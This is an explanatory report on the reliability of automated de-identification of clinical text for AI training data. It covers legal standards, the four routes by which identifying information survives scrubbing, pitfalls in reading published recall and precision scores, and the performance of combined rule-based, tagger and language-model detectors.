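# How Reliable Is Automated Language-Model Sanitization of Training Data?

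## What sanitization removes and where sensitive information can survive

Sanitization, or scrubbing, is the automatic removal or replacement of sensitive content in text before someone shares the text or trains a model on it. The software, called a scrubber, may use hand-written rules, taggers trained on labeled examples, language models, or a mixture of these. In a company's chat logs, the targets include passwords and account numbers as well as names. In a hospital's notes, they are mostly details that reveal who the patient is, and the task is called de-identification. Most of the evidence on how well scrubbers perform also comes from clinical notes. Ford, Pillinger and colleagues (2025), in *What is the patient re-identification risk from using de-identified clinical free text*, begin their history of automated systems in 2004.

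Hospitals now rely on sanitization when they share patient data with technology firms. In 2026 Mayo Clinic and Microsoft announced that they are building a health model with Mayo's de-identified clinical data. Microsoft plans to offer the model to organizations worldwide through its Azure cloud service. Mayo's research platform gives access to de-identified records of more than 15.2 million patients, including 1.65 billion clinical notes, according to the trade news site DOTmed. If a scrubber left an identifier in one note per thousand (a hypothetical rate), 1.65 million notes in a collection of that size would still contain one. Other US teaching hospitals are making similar arrangements. *Academic Medical Centers Partner with Industry for Co-Development of Clinical AI* (Athni, 2026) describes the usual exchange, in which the hospital contributes de-identified patient data and clinical expertise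 and the technology firm contributes models and engineers. The hospital's legal position and the firm's freedom to use the text both depend on the scrubbing. Patients depend on it too, but have no practical way to check it.

### From raw text to training data

The process starts with raw text exported from a record system or a log. In the detection step, the scrubber marks each span of text it classifies as sensitive, such as the two-word name "Maya Chen". Privacy Filter, a model that OpenAI released in April 2026 for anyone to download, is a typical language-model detector. OpenAI took a pretrained model and trained it further to label every token (a word or piece of a word) instead of writing text. The labels come from a fixed set covering eight categories: people, addresses, emails, telephone numbers, web addresses, dates, account numbers, and secrets such as passwords. A second procedure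 then joins the labels into coherent spans. Developers can adjust the filter to miss fewer sensitive spans but remove more harmless text, or the reverse.

The scrubber then replaces each identifier with either a placeholder, such as [NAME], or a surrogate, which is a realistic invented value. Next, someone has to check the output. Most published checks compare it with a gold standard, which is an answer key that people have marked by hand. For example, two nurses might underline every name and date in 200 notes. The resulting score measures how well the software did on those 200 notes, so a sample from the batch about to be released needs its own check.

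*Governance Considerations for a Public Repository of Artificial Intelligence Training Datasets* (2026), which the research organization NORC prepared for the US health department, proposes two tiers of release. Anyone could obtain low-risk data, while de-identified but sensitive records, such as those of people with rare diseases, would require an application and a signed agreement. NORC also wants every dataset to have a documented method of de-identification and a formal statistical evaluation of the re-identification risk, the risk that somebody links a record back to the person it describes. After release, the developer trains a model on the text, and correcting the file is then no longer enough to fix a missed name.

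### What the rules require

Both US and European law rely on the distinction between direct identifiers and quasi-identifiers. A direct identifier, such as a medical record number, can identify a person by itself. A quasi-identifier, such as a date, a town or a rare diagnosis, identifies someone only in combination with others. The EDPB's *Guidelines 02/2026 on Anonymisation* (2026), a draft from the board that brings together Europe's data protection authorities, gives the example of a busy street where many people are wearing black suits and many are walking dogs, but only one person is doing both.

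The effect is large even with ordinary facts. According to estimates cited by the US health department (HHS), the combination of full birth date, sex and five-digit ZIP code is unique for over half of US residents. If the birth date is reduced to the year and the ZIP code to its first three digits, the share falls to about 0.04%. The first figure is disputed, but both estimates that Rijo (2026) traces in *Explaining de-identification* are above half. The earlier estimate is 87% and the later one, whose author could not explain the gap, is 63%.

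Safe Harbor uses this kind of coarsening. It is one of two ways a hospital can treat records as de-identified under the Privacy Rule of HIPAA, the US health privacy law. The rule covers protected health information (PHI), meaning health information that someone could link to a person. Under Safe Harbor, the hospital must remove 18 categories of identifiers of the patient and the patient's relatives, employers and household members. The list includes names, telephone numbers, email addresses, record numbers and full-face photographs. The list also includes places smaller than a state, though the hospital may keep the first three digits of a ZIP code if more than 20,000 people live in the area they cover. The hospital keeps only the year of each date and puts all ages over 89 in one group. The last category covers any other unique number, characteristic or code.

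Besides removing the 18 categories, the hospital must have no "actual knowledge" that what remains could identify someone. HHS interprets this as clear and direct knowledge about the data in hand, so reading studies of re-identification does not by itself count. Free text falls under the same rule as database fields, with some room for judgement. If a note describes the patient as a vice president of the state university, the hospital must remove that description. It may keep the words "Newark, NJ" if they stand alone and nobody can tell whether they refer to the patient's home or the site of a car accident.

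The second route is expert determination, in which a person with suitable statistical knowledge concludes and documents that there is a "very small" risk that an anticipated recipient could identify a patient from the information, alone or combined with other reasonably available information. HHS does not define "very small" numerically, and it states that both routes leave some risk even when properly followed.

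European law uses a general test instead of a list of identifiers to remove. Under GDPR's *Recital 26* (2016), part of the preamble to the EU's data protection regulation, data is anonymous if no one could identify the person by means "reasonably likely to be used". The EDPB explains that the likelihood of identification must be insignificant in practice but need not be zero. It depends on what else the holder of the data can obtain, what identification would cost them and what technology they have. The same file may therefore be anonymous for one organization and personal data for another. It may also stop being anonymous as techniques improve and more information becomes public. If some people in a dataset remain identifiable, the whole dataset counts as personal data unless the holder handles their records separately.

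These guidelines are still in draft, and Inside Privacy's *EDPB publishes draft guidelines on anonymisation* (2026) gives 30 October 2026 as the close of the consultation. The underlying law is also under negotiation, but White reports in *EU member states finalize negotiating stance on Digital Omnibus* that the member states agreed in October 2026 to keep the existing definition of personal data.

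"De-identified" thus means that someone removed certain items from a note by a recognized method, while "anonymous" means that nobody likely to obtain the note could realistically work out whom it describes. De-identification is enough in the United States, where properly de-identified records are no longer PHI and the Privacy Rule does not restrict their use. In the UK and the EU, Ford and colleagues explain, de-identification is legally the same as pseudonymization, so the records are still personal data and carry the corresponding duties. The EDPB tells organizations to avoid both "de-identified" and "anonymous" wherever people are still identifiable, and OpenAI warns that its filter is "not an anonymization tool".

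### One note, before and after

The note below, its patient and its town are invented. The right-hand column shows what a plausible scrubber following Safe Harbor's list might produce from it. Wilson disease is a rare inherited disorder in which copper builds up in the body, and Kayser-Fleischer rings are a sign of it in the eye.

| Line | Original | After scrubbing |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Seen 14 March 2025: Marian Kowalczyk, born 2 September 1971, record no. 4471902. | Seen [DATE]: [NAME], born [DATE], record no. [ID]. |
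| 2 | Large-animal vet in Alder Falls, Vermont; teenage triplets. | Large-animal vet in [PLACE], Vermont; teenage triplets. |
| 3 | Wilson disease since 2009; Kayser-Fleischer rings; on penicillamine. | Wilson disease since 2009; [NAME] rings; on penicillamine. |
| 4 | Hysterectomy 2019. Foley catheter out next day. | Hysterectomy 2019. [NAME] catheter out next day. |
| 5 | Drank heavily in 2021 after divorce; none since. | Drank heavily in 2021 after divorce; none since. |
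| 6 | kowalcyzk prefers calls before 8, on 802-555-0143. | kowalcyzk prefers calls before 8, on [PHONE]. |

A careful human reader would mark seven identifiers in this note: two dates, the name, the record number, the town, the telephone number and the misspelled surname in line 6. Those seven marks are the gold standard, and the scrubber caught six of them.

Recall is the share of the items needing removal that the scrubber removed, here six out of seven, or 86%. Precision is the share of its removals that were right. Two of the scrubber's eight replacements were of medical terms that contain surnames, so precision is six out of eight, or 75%. Low precision damages the text but doesn't expose anyone. Examples are easy to find. In OpenAI's own demonstration, the filter masks a product's launch date as a private date. This kind of error matters little in an office email but would matter more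 in a record of when symptoms began. All-or-nothing recall is a stricter measure that counts a document as a success only if the scrubber caught every instance.

Any such figure comes from a sample, and a confidence interval gives the range of true values reasonably compatible with that sample. A scrubber that catches 98 of 100 identifiers has a measured recall of 98%, but the 95% interval runs from about 93% to above 99%. At the lower end, the scrubber would miss about 7% of identifiers, more than three times the measured 2%.

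### Four ways information survives

The scrubber missed the misspelled surname in line 6, which has no capital letter and matches no list of names. An identifier left in the released text this way is called a leak. Ford and colleagues point out that a single leak, such as one part of a name, is usually too little to identify anyone. That is fair for a common surname like Smith, but a rare surname in a note about a vet in Vermont comes much closer to a full identification, even with two letters swapped.

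Even if the scrubber had caught it, lines 2 and 3 would still describe a large-animal vet in Vermont with teenage triplets and Wilson disease. None of these facts is on Safe Harbor's list, and a detector with OpenAI's eight categories would miss them even if it worked perfectly, because it has no label for an occupation, a diagnosis or a set of triplets. An outsider could identify the patient by finding some of the same facts in sources that contain names. A public register of licensed vets would narrow the search, and a local newspaper story about the triplets might identify the patient. Ford and colleagues give a similar example from British records, a patient on the 14th floor of a council block with a broken lift, and note that free text is more likely than database fields to contain such details. They add that this method works for only one patient at a time, but the EDPB expects AI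 agents to reduce the time and cost of such searches. Safe Harbor's knowledge condition offers some protection, since a hospital that recognized the combination could not release the note as it stands. However, that depends on someone noticing the combination, and nobody reads a million notes before release.

Line 4 mentions a hysterectomy, so the patient is almost certainly female, although the note never states the patient's sex. Guessing an unstated fact in this way is called attribute inference. *Paradox of De-identification* (Jiang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) gives a two-line example in which the birth date and ZIP code are blacked out, but a patient who "is pregnant and loves dressage" is still evidently a woman, and probably one from an affluent neighbourhood. Jiang, Liu and colleagues also trained a language model on scrubbed notes from a New York hospital, and it recovered patients'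 sex with over 99.7% accuracy. This result is less alarming than it looks because sex is not among the 18 categories, so words such as "she" and "female" may well have remained in many notes. The model was far less accurate at recovering the month in which a note was written, but it still did better than chance. Inferred facts matter because each one is another quasi-identifier that can be combined with the rest, as in the previous route.

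The last route opens only after training, because a model may retain pieces of its training text, or at least associations from it. Someone who already knows the vet could prompt such a model with the occupation, the state and the triplets, and it might produce the drinking in line 5. The EDPB describes this use of outside information to draw out something new about an individual. It also describes membership inference, which means determining that a given person's data were in the training set. If a hospital had trained the model only on patients of a liver clinic, membership alone would reveal that the person was a patient there. Ford and colleagues judge the risk from clinical text to be very low when it is de-identified and researchers work on it inside a secure environment. But a model trained there and then offered to customers elsewhere makes whatever it has retained available to people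 who could not have opened the notes.

If a better scrubber caught "kowalcyzk", recall on this note would rise from 86% to 100%, but lines 2 to 5 would still describe the same vet, with the same children, illness, operation and history of drinking. Recall measures only missed identifiers, the first of the four routes, so it would be 100% even if someone could identify her through the other three.

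## Reading published recall scores

A recall score measures only missed identifiers, and even that measurement depends on which notes the testers used, what they counted as an identifier, and how much of each identifier the scrubber had to remove. Using different notes or a different scoring rule can change the same software's score by around ten points.

### Making and scoring a benchmark

A benchmark is a fixed set of texts with a gold standard, so researchers can test different scrubbers on the same data. To make one, researchers draw notes from a hospital's records and have at least two people mark the identifiers independently, following written guidelines. Someone then settles the disagreements. If the researchers want to share the notes, they replace the real identifiers with surrogates. They usually release some notes for training and keep the rest as a test set.

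The 2014 i2b2 corpus was the standard test for a decade. A US research programme built it for a competition between de-identification systems. It contains 1,304 notes from 296 patients, according to *OpenDeID Pipeline for Unstructured Electronic Health Record Text Notes*. *Examining the Generalizability of Pretrained De-identification Transformer Models on Narrative Nursing Notes* (Chen, Bokhari and colleagues, 2024) reports that the test portion has 514 notes, with a median of 18 identifiers each.

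The scoring rule matters most when a scrubber catches only part of an identifier. For example, a note might contain "Marian Kowalczyk" and the scrubber might remove only "Marian". Under strict matching, which requires exact boundaries, this is a miss. *A local language model layered with rule-based and neural detectors* (Burkin, 2026) counts any overlap as a find in its main measure, so this is a success even though the surname remains. *SHIELD* (Posada, Datta and colleagues, 2026) requires the scrubber to cover at least 80% of the identifier's length, so this is a miss. Scoring by words gives half credit. John Snow Labs, a company that sells de-identification software, quotes an independent test of Presidio, a free Microsoft tool, on 300 Australian cancer documents. Presidio's recall was 81% under strict matching and 90% under a relaxed rule.

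Systems trained on the i2b2 notes now score so close to the maximum that the test can hardly distinguish between them. The model in *Customization scenarios for de-identification of clinical notes* missed 116 of 15,201 identifiers, a recall of about 99%. Fourteen of the misses were names. Three were doctors' initials, one was the "I" in a name of the form "John Smith I", and one was an apostrophe-s that the annotators had mislabeled. The other nine were names that are also ordinary words, such as "Guy" and "Strong". Half a percentage point of recall on this test is 76 identifiers. With so few misses left, oddities and mistakes in the answer key make up a good part of any difference in scores.

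A score of 98% on i2b2 is also weak evidence about other text. Chen and colleagues trained two models on the i2b2 notes and ran them on 1,334 nursing notes from a US teaching hospital. F1, which combines precision and recall and is low if either is low, fell from 97.8% to 93.2% for the better model and from 96.3% to 83.4% for the other. The i2b2 corpus is also closed to new users, as Burkin notes, so they cannot rerun the test to check a published score.

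### Precision and human performance

*Benchmarking transformer-based models for medical record de-identification* (Kuo, Soltan and colleagues, 2025) is the largest recent British test. It used 3,650 radiology and tissue reports from Oxford's public hospitals. Two clinicians redacted each record by hand and agreed on a final key, which marked 17,496 of 479,760 words as identifying. Between April and June 2024, the team tested four dedicated tools and five language models (GPT-4-0125, GPT-3.5-turbo-0125, Llama-3-8B, Phi-3-mini and Gemma-7b). These language models are now several generations old, so the results are a poor guide to what a current model would score.

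Microsoft's Azure de-identification service did best overall, with 95.0% recall and 92.8% precision. GPT-4, with ten worked examples in its prompt, had 92.4% recall and 87.4% precision. A single clinician found 98.6% of what a senior colleague had marked, but this figure is not quite comparable because the software was scored against the joint key.

Llama-3-8B's recall was 99.0%, higher than the Azure service's or the clinician's. But its precision was 7.7%, so about twelve of every thirteen words it removed were harmless. A recall score is worth very little without a precision score, because a program that deleted every word would have perfect recall.

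The Azure service also found 97.6% of names, but 6,870 of the 6,901 names in the records belonged to health workers and only 31 to patients or their relatives. The service could have missed all 31 and still scored above 97%. Kuo and colleagues acknowledge that they cannot report how well any tool protects patients' names.

### Averages and weak categories

Stanford's SHIELD benchmark is designed for variety rather than size. An algorithm picked its 1,381 notes to cover patients of different ages, sexes and ethnic groups, and many note types and lengths. The notes contain 10,229 marked spans in nine categories. A language model made the first marks, two of twelve trained people reviewed each note, and a senior annotator settled disagreements.

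Posada and colleagues then used distillation, training small models to imitate a large one. Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash labeled about 13,000 other Stanford notes, and the team trained the small models on those labels. The best small model runs on an ordinary workstation inside the hospital and reached 88% recall and 89% precision on SHIELD.

The 88% is a micro average, which pools all the spans, so common categories dominate it. The macro average, which gives each of the nine categories equal weight, was 81%. Dates make up 35% of the spans, and the model found 94% of them. Locations make up only 4%, and the model found 55% of them. It left about 200 locations in the text, roughly one in six of all the spans it missed. None of the four large language models the team tested found more than 66% of the locations, so a bigger model would not have solved the problem.

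*De-identification of child protection intake reports using relationship-based replacement (DI-REBAR)* (Lukmanjaya, Cox and colleagues, 2026) describes a scrubber built from rules and official lists for reports to South Australia's child protection department. On 100 reports annotated by one person, recall was between 92% and 100% for seven categories, including 92% for names and almost 100% for telephone numbers and dates. It was 62% for hospitals and 61% for early learning centres, largely because the writers of the reports shortened, varied or misspelled names that the official lists give in full.

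Those two weak categories account for only 69 of the roughly 12,900 identifiers in the test. Pooled recall is about 95%, and it would have dropped by only a third of a percentage point if the tool had missed every hospital and every learning centre. The recall estimates for both categories are also rough. With only 17 mentions of learning centres, the true recall for that category could plausibly be anywhere from about 40% to 80%.

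High recall can also leave many names in the text. The test reports contain 7,464 mentions of names, so at 92% recall about 600 remained, or six per report. Many were nicknames, misspellings or names of people missing from the form's structured fields. Lukmanjaya and colleagues take the recall on direct identifiers as a sign of effective risk mitigation. That is defensible for their purpose because the output stays in a controlled environment and they still want human reviewers to check it. For a public release, six leaks per report would be far too many.

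### One identifier or one whole note

Someone releasing notes also needs to know how many are free of identifiers after sanitization. Dorémus, Russon and colleagues (2025), in *Harnessing Moderate-Sized Language Models for Reliable Patient Data Deidentification*, measured this on notes that nurses typed at the emergency desk of Bordeaux University Hospital. They trained three language models on local notes and tested them on 3,000 others, of which 935 contained at least one identifier.

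The best model was Mistral 7B, which dates from 2023 and is small enough to run on a personal computer. It removed 96.25% of the identifiers. It fully cleaned 93.26% of the 935 notes and left at least one identifier in each of the other 63. It missed locations in 44 of those notes, most of which contained the name of a hospital or social service. For 29 of the 63, it returned the word ANONYMOUS, which it was supposed to use only for notes with nothing to remove.

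For names alone, the score per note was 99.15%. Four notes failed, three because of a doctor's name and one because of a patient's. The paper also reports 99.8% for names with the same four failures, so the two figures must use different denominators. The team chose which stage of training to report after seeing the test scores, which tends to raise the result a little.

The scores per identifier and per note are close in Bordeaux because the notes are short, and those with any identifiers had only about two on average. If misses fell at random, the same 96.25% recall per identifier would catch all 18 identifiers in a typical i2b2 note only about half the time. A patient with dozens of notes has many more chances of a leak.

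### Size and speed

Large language models do not necessarily have higher recall than small ones. In *Towards Fair and Efficient De-identification*, Zambare, Aghakasiri and colleagues (2026) ran rule-based tools, language models of several sizes, and encoders on the same notes. Encoders label the words of a passage instead of writing new text. The team trained the encoders and the smaller language models on 1,000 US discharge summaries and timed each system on 100 more. The table gives model sizes in billions of parameters, the adjustable numbers inside a model.

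| System | Preparation | Recall | Precision | Words per second |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ClinicalBERT (encoder) | 1,000 training notes | 99% | 99% | 2,446 |
| Llama, 1 billion | 1,000 training notes | 96% | 97% | 1,271 |
| Llama, 8 billion | 1,000 training notes | 97% | 97% | 423 |
| Llama, 70 billion | prompt with one example | 97% | 75% | 10 |
| Presidio | none | 91% | 61% | 4,931 |
| pyDeid (rules) | none | 68% | 67% | 4,490 |

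Processing a million notes of this length on the test hardware would take ClinicalBERT about six and a half days and the largest Llama about four years. The gap has since narrowed. In November 2026 Burkin ran a newer 26-billion-parameter model on a single desktop graphics card at 7.5 seconds per discharge summary, or about three months for a million.

The accuracy figures favor the encoders, which were trained on 1,000 notes, while the largest models had only a prompt. A program had also filled both the training and test notes with invented US identifiers from fixed lists, so a trained model could learn the program's patterns. When Zambare and colleagues substituted names, addresses and numbers typical of Mandarin, Spanish, Hindi, French or Bengali speakers, recall fell from 99% to between 75% and 83% for BERT, the basic encoder, but stayed at 95% or above for the largest Llama model. With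 BERT's lower recall, a hospital relying on it would leak an identifier from a patient with a Bengali name about 25 times as often as the 99% score suggests. However, simply training BERT on several kinds of identifiers raised its recall to at least 98% for each of the five languages, even when that language was left out of training.

### Why the studies are hard to compare

*Not What the Doctor Ordered* (Aghakasiri, Zambare and colleagues, 2025) surveys the studies that used generative language models for de-identification. It finds that the methods are very hard to rank because the studies used different data and metrics. Many teams tested on private notes that nobody else can obtain, and others used different portions of the same public data. Some did not publish their final prompts, and some used closed models such as GPT-4, which outsiders cannot inspect or preserve.

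Several studies reported only accuracy, the share of all words the system labeled correctly. This is a poor measure because most words in a note are harmless. On the Oxford records, a program that removed nothing would be 96% accurate. The survey's table lists two tests of GPT-4 on i2b2 notes, both without worked examples, in which accuracy was 99% and 41%. This gap more likely comes from different prompts and definitions than from the model.

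Another complaint is that sanitization can damage the medical content. Aghakasiri and colleagues ran Llama 3.3 on 204 referral letters from Alberta, and it found 99% of the identifying words, but a quarter of what it removed was ordinary text. Precision counts such errors equally, whether the model removed a drug's name or the word "the". A generative model can also rewrite text it should have copied. In the Oxford test, Gemma-7b invented an injury from the previous month and added treatment advice.

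They found only one earlier study that had measured the loss of clinical information. It used a program to predict diagnosis codes from each note before and after scrubbing and compared the two sets. Clinical experts who checked this measure found it performed poorly. For instance, it overlooks changes to a patient's family situation or employment, which can affect treatment without changing the diagnosis. The survey instead uses a language model to look for clinically relevant changes sentence by sentence. In the 2026 comparison by the same group, every system except Presidio scored at least 98% on this measure, so serious damage may be uncommon with well-chosen models, provided the language model's judgements are reliable.

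### From one hospital to another

A tagger trained on i2b2 transferred poorly to a set of intensive-care nursing notes, where it found 39% of the names while dictionary tools found 97%. Burkin quotes this comparison and credits it to *Pyclipse*, a 2023 paper by Callandra Moore and colleagues about a de-identification library.

The notes come from PhysioNet, an archive of medical data, and were also used to develop deid, a well-known dictionary tool. Deid's default settings include lists of patients, staff and places compiled for these notes. Neamatullah, Douglass and colleagues (2008), in *Automated de-identification of free-text medical records*, found that recall on the notes dropped from 96.7% to 83.4% without the customized lists. A dictionary tool that scores 97% on these notes is therefore probably using lists made for them, and another hospital would have to compile its own lists to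 get a similar score.

The 39% is not typical of i2b2 training either. Burkin ran a different i2b2-trained tagger on about half of the same notes, and it found 87% of identifiers of all kinds. In the nursing notes that Chen and colleagues used, their better model found 99.7% of the names of patients and their relatives. Their reviewers could see the model's output while checking, which made them more likely to miss names it had missed. That could inflate the score, but it could hardly explain a gap of sixty points. The 39% is a documented bad case, and a hospital cannot know in advance whether its own result will be similarly bad.

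Smaller losses are common. Hellemans, Stroobants and colleagues trained a Dutch-language model on notes from Antwerp University Hospital (*MedDeID enables locally governed clinical-text de-identification from real or synthetic training data*, 2026). The model caught 98.9% of the identifying text in other notes from the hospital and 87.0% in notes from a Belgian general practice. The share caught by Qwen3-8B, a language model running on local hardware, fell from 84.2% to 60.8%. Every system they tested did worse on the general practice notes.

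Recall drops mostly on names that differ from place to place, such as those of hospitals and towns, and less on dates, which look much the same everywhere. *A study of deep learning methods for de-identification of clinical notes* (Yang, Lyu and colleagues, 2019) measured strict recall of 98% for dates, 50% for institutions and 42% for cities on notes from the University of Florida. The small SHIELD model found 79% of hospital names at Stanford and 39% in i2b2.

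Even telephone numbers can have a local form. AnonCAT, one of the dedicated tools in the Oxford test, at first caught only 24% of telephone numbers because it did not recognize the hospitals' internal extensions and pager numbers. After the team expanded its categories and trained it on 365 Oxford records, it caught 99%, but its recall on names fell from 98% to 79%. Anyone who adapts a tool to fix one category therefore has to measure the others again. Scores also vary by document type, even within one hospital group. GPT-4's F1 in Oxford was 94.9% on tissue reports, which follow a template, and 67.2% on free-form reports of bone and joint X-rays, where many fractures are named after people.

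Some tools do transfer well to outside data. Builtjes (2026) reports that a Dutch tool had 98.5% recall on its developers' own test set and 98.6% on an outside set of radiology, pathology and emergency reports. OpenAI's Privacy Filter found 34% and 50% of the identifiers in the same two sets, presumably in part because it has no specific label for hospitals or patient numbers. A buyer who had seen only its general-purpose scores would not have expected recall this low.

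### What to ask of a quoted score

- **Who ran the test, and what do they sell?** John Snow Labs publishes comparisons between its own software and its rivals'. The winner in Oxford was a Microsoft product. Microsoft supplied it free, supported one of the researchers with a grant and paid the $1,000 computing bill, though it had no say in the design or analysis. Burkin developed the toolkit under test but gives it away.
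- **Whose notes were they?** A score on notes from the hospital that supplied the training data is likely to be higher than the score anywhere else.
- **What counted as a success?** The answer may be any overlap, an exact match, a word or a whole note.
- **What are the precision and the recall for each category, with counts?** For names, ask how many belonged to patients.
- **Which version of the software was it, with what prompt and settings, and when?**
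- **Who made the answer key?** Annotators miss identifiers too, as a study at Texas Children's Hospital found, and they may miss more if they start from a model's suggestions.

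## Choosing and combining detectors

A scrubber can remove only what its detectors find. Common detectors are patterns, name lists, matching against the patient's record, trained taggers and prompted language models. Each kind misses different identifiers, so most scrubbers combine several. A combination usually finds more of them than any single detector in it, but it also removes more harmless text.

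### What each detector finds and misses

A pattern describes the shape of an identifier. For US telephone numbers, it might look for groups of three, three and four digits with hyphens between them. In the note about Marian Kowalczyk, patterns would catch the telephone number and both dates but not her name or town. Patterns rarely flag text that isn't an identifier. *Institution-Specific LLM Prompting Recovers PHI That De-identification Systems and Their Gold Standards* (Palacios, Neeley and colleagues, 2026) reports 57% recall at 96% precision for patterns alone on 100 cancer notes from Texas Children's Hospital. *TIDE 2.0* (Posada, Datta and Desai, 2026) reports 42% recall at 97% precision for the pattern layer of Stanford's scrubber, which also contains some word lists. The difference in recall probably comes from dates, which made up 72% of the identifiers in Texas and 35% at Stanford.

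Name lists work by looking up each word, so they miss misspellings such as "kowalcyzk" and cannot distinguish the surname Strong from the adjective. General lists add little to a good language model. When Burkin added lists of US Census names and places to a model, recall rose from 96.3% to 96.7% and precision fell from 72% to 52%. Local lists can help much more. The hospital list in the dictionary tool deid accounts for 11 points of the tool's recall on the nursing notes it was built for, though Burkin did not test such a list alongside a language model.

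A hospital's database holds each patient's name, birth date and record number, so software can search the patient's notes for those exact values. This should catch even a rare surname that was absent from the models' training data. It misses nicknames, misspellings and people who are not in the record, such as a neighbor. There is little evidence on how much it adds. Burkin's toolkit includes such a detector, but his test notes came without patient records, so he could not test it. Palacios and colleagues ran TiDE, Stanford's older tool, on 49 neurology notes with and without the patients' known identifiers, and recall was about 97% both times. However, overall recall is a poor measure of the benefit, because patients' own names may be a tiny share of all identifiers, as they were in Oxford. Catching every one of them could hardly change overall recall.

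Trained taggers label each word according to its context, so they can recognize a name that is on no list. They cannot find a category they have no label for. Two of the taggers in the *TIDE 2.0* comparison had no label for ages, locations or web addresses and scored zero on all three. Taggers also depend on the formats in their training notes. Stanford's own tagger found 85% of telephone numbers in Stanford's notes but 56% in the i2b2 notes, and its recall for record numbers and other IDs fell from 90% to 64%. Adding patterns to this tagger changed its overall recall by less than half a percentage point on either set of notes. General-purpose taggers can also mark too much. In Texas, one of them combined with patterns had a precision of only 34% because it marked drugs, diagnoses and body parts as names.

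Prompted language models work from written instructions, sometimes with a few examples. They are good at finding identifiers with odd formats, such as a pager number that is recognizable only from the surrounding words. The four best models in Texas found on average 49 percentage points more of the telephone numbers than TiDE, which ran without its usual list of known identifiers. These models often missed the hospital's own abbreviations unless the prompt named them. Precision varies greatly between models. DeepSeek V3.2 had 98.3% recall but made 2,264 wrong removals, while Claude Sonnet 4.6 had 96.0% recall and made 679. Adding examples to the prompt can improve precision. In one of Burkin's trials, forty fictional notes with answers raised it from 77% to 84% and left recall at 95.9%.

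### Listing identifiers or rewriting the note

A language model can return a list of identifiers for ordinary software to replace in the original note, or it can write out the whole note again with placeholders. With a list, the software leaves everything except the listed items unchanged.

The software still has to locate each item, and language models are unreliable at giving character positions. RedactOR, a system at Oracle Health (Singh, Dzialo and colleagues, 2025), instead asks the model to return a few neighboring words with each identifier. If a patient is "76 years old" and takes 76 mg of aspirin, the model returns the whole phrase about age, so the software doesn't redact the dose. Returning only the identifiers and their neighboring words also cuts the model's output by about half, which saves time and money.

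Burkin's toolkit needs only the text and type of each identifier from the model, and it replaces that text wherever it occurs as a whole word. It ignores any listed item that does not occur in the note, so an invented name cannot enter the output. But if the model corrected "kowalcyzk" to "Kowalczyk" when making its list, the software would find the correct spelling in line 1 and leave the misspelled surname in line 6.

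Rewriting adds several kinds of failure, and truncation is the simplest. The Texas prompts told each model to return the exact text of the note with placeholders. GPT-oss-20B, a small OpenAI model, sometimes used up its output limit on reasoning and cut notes short. A truncated note can look well scrubbed because the missing text takes its identifiers with it. Palacios and colleagues therefore counted any output less than half as long as the original as a complete failure, though a note that had lost only its last third would still pass.

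A rewriting model may also add text. Gemma-7b's invented injury was the worst case in the Oxford study, but Kuo and colleagues also saw Phi-3-mini and Llama-3-8B add comments about the task or long runs of punctuation. Both stopped once the prompt contained ten worked examples. The team found nothing invented by the dedicated tools or in the samples of 50 outputs it read from GPT-4, although GPT-4's true rate could still be as high as 6% given that sample size.

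Silent changes are harder to notice because the altered note reads normally. Aghakasiri and colleagues warn that a model working on a whole note may change passages unrelated to identifiers. *Anonpsy* (2026), which proposes a method for psychiatric case histories, argues that free rewriting can easily alter a history's diagnostic logic while the text still looks plausible. For example, if a rewritten note placed a bereavement after the first symptoms instead of before them, a reader might reach a different diagnosis. Nobody seems to have measured how often this happens with current models, but a hospital that only wants identifiers removed can avoid the risk by asking the model for a list of them.

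### Burkin's test of a combined scrubber

Burkin's evaluation, published in November 2026, measures what each detector adds to a combination. His toolkit, DeidSharp, runs its detectors in parallel and replaces every span that any of them reports. The detectors include a language model, Gemma 4, running on one graphics card with 16 GB of memory, and a tagger trained on the i2b2 notes.

Burkin used three collections. The first was PhysioNet's 2,434 nursing notes, from 163 patients. The second was 1,000 discharge summaries from a Boston hospital, in which the real identifiers had already been replaced with blanks. He filled the blanks with invented values, so he knew where every identifier was. The third was 1,051 synthetic search queries. Most of the better tools scored above 99% on these, so the results hardly distinguished them. He split the two clinical collections by patient, using one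 half to adjust the detectors and the other for the published results.

The table shows recall and precision on the tuning half of the nursing notes, which contained 844 identifiers.

| Detectors | Recall | Precision |
|---|---|---|
| Patterns | 25.7% | 87.1% |
| Tagger | 87.0% | 58.3% |
| Language model | 95.6% | 87.6% |
| Tagger and language model | 98.7% | 57.1% |
| Language model and the tagger's places only | 97.9% | 74.7% |

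The tagger helped most with places, finding 19 of the 23 that the language model had missed. The union of the two models left 11 identifiers in the notes. It would have left about 5 if their misses had been unrelated, so some identifiers are difficult for both. Adding more detectors of the same kinds would therefore probably help less than their individual scores suggest, though some unions contain as many as thirteen detectors.

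On the held-out half of the nursing notes, the union of patterns, tagger and language model missed 10 of 889 identifiers, a recall of 98.9%. Burkin calls this the recall-first stack. Its precision was 54.3%, so nearly half of what it removed was harmless text. The precision-first stack, which leaves out the tagger, missed 31 identifiers at 83.2% precision. Using the tagger prevented 21 leaks but added roughly 570 wrong removals, or about 27 for each leak prevented.

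The damage is smaller than it sounds, because these notes contain fewer than one identifier each on average, so even a few mistakes per note lower precision sharply. The recall-first stack removed 0.57% of the harmless text and the precision-first stack 0.15%. How much this matters depends on which words were removed. Aghakasiri and colleagues had a computer scientist and a physician review 500 wrong removals by each of several systems on the Alberta referral letters. For Llama 3.3, 89 of the 500 affected clinically relevant information, against 14 for a tagger combined with Presidio. But the combination made twelve times as many wrong removals overall, so its estimated total of clinically relevant losses was higher, at about 830 against 430 for Llama.

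Before the final run, Burkin wrote down four predictions, two for each clinical collection, comparing his stacks with the Stanford/Penn de-identifier, the existing model that had done best during development. He predicted that the recall-first stack would find more identifiers than Stanford/Penn, and that the precision-first stack would have higher precision and lose no more than two points of recall. All four predictions held. On the nursing notes, the recall-first stack's recall was 2.8 points higher than Stanford/Penn's (95% interval 1.4 to 4.4), and its precision was 9.3 points lower. The precision-first stack matched Stanford/Penn's recall, and its precision was almost 20 points higher.

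These predictions are weaker evidence than they seem because Burkin had already seen earlier results on the same held-out notes, and only his own project log shows when he made the predictions. He describes them more as a check that the software hasn't gotten worse than as a test of a new effect.

The results on the discharge summaries need even more caution. The recall-first stack found 95.3% of the identifiers and Stanford/Penn found 73.8%, but nearly all of the gap came from blanks whose context didn't make clear what they had contained. Burkin filled these blanks with names after checking a sample of 100, and those names made up 44% of the identifiers. The recall-first stack found 89% of them and Stanford/Penn found 41%. Both found more than 99% of the other identifiers. The three-point gain on the nursing notes is probably a better guide to the gain a hospital would get.

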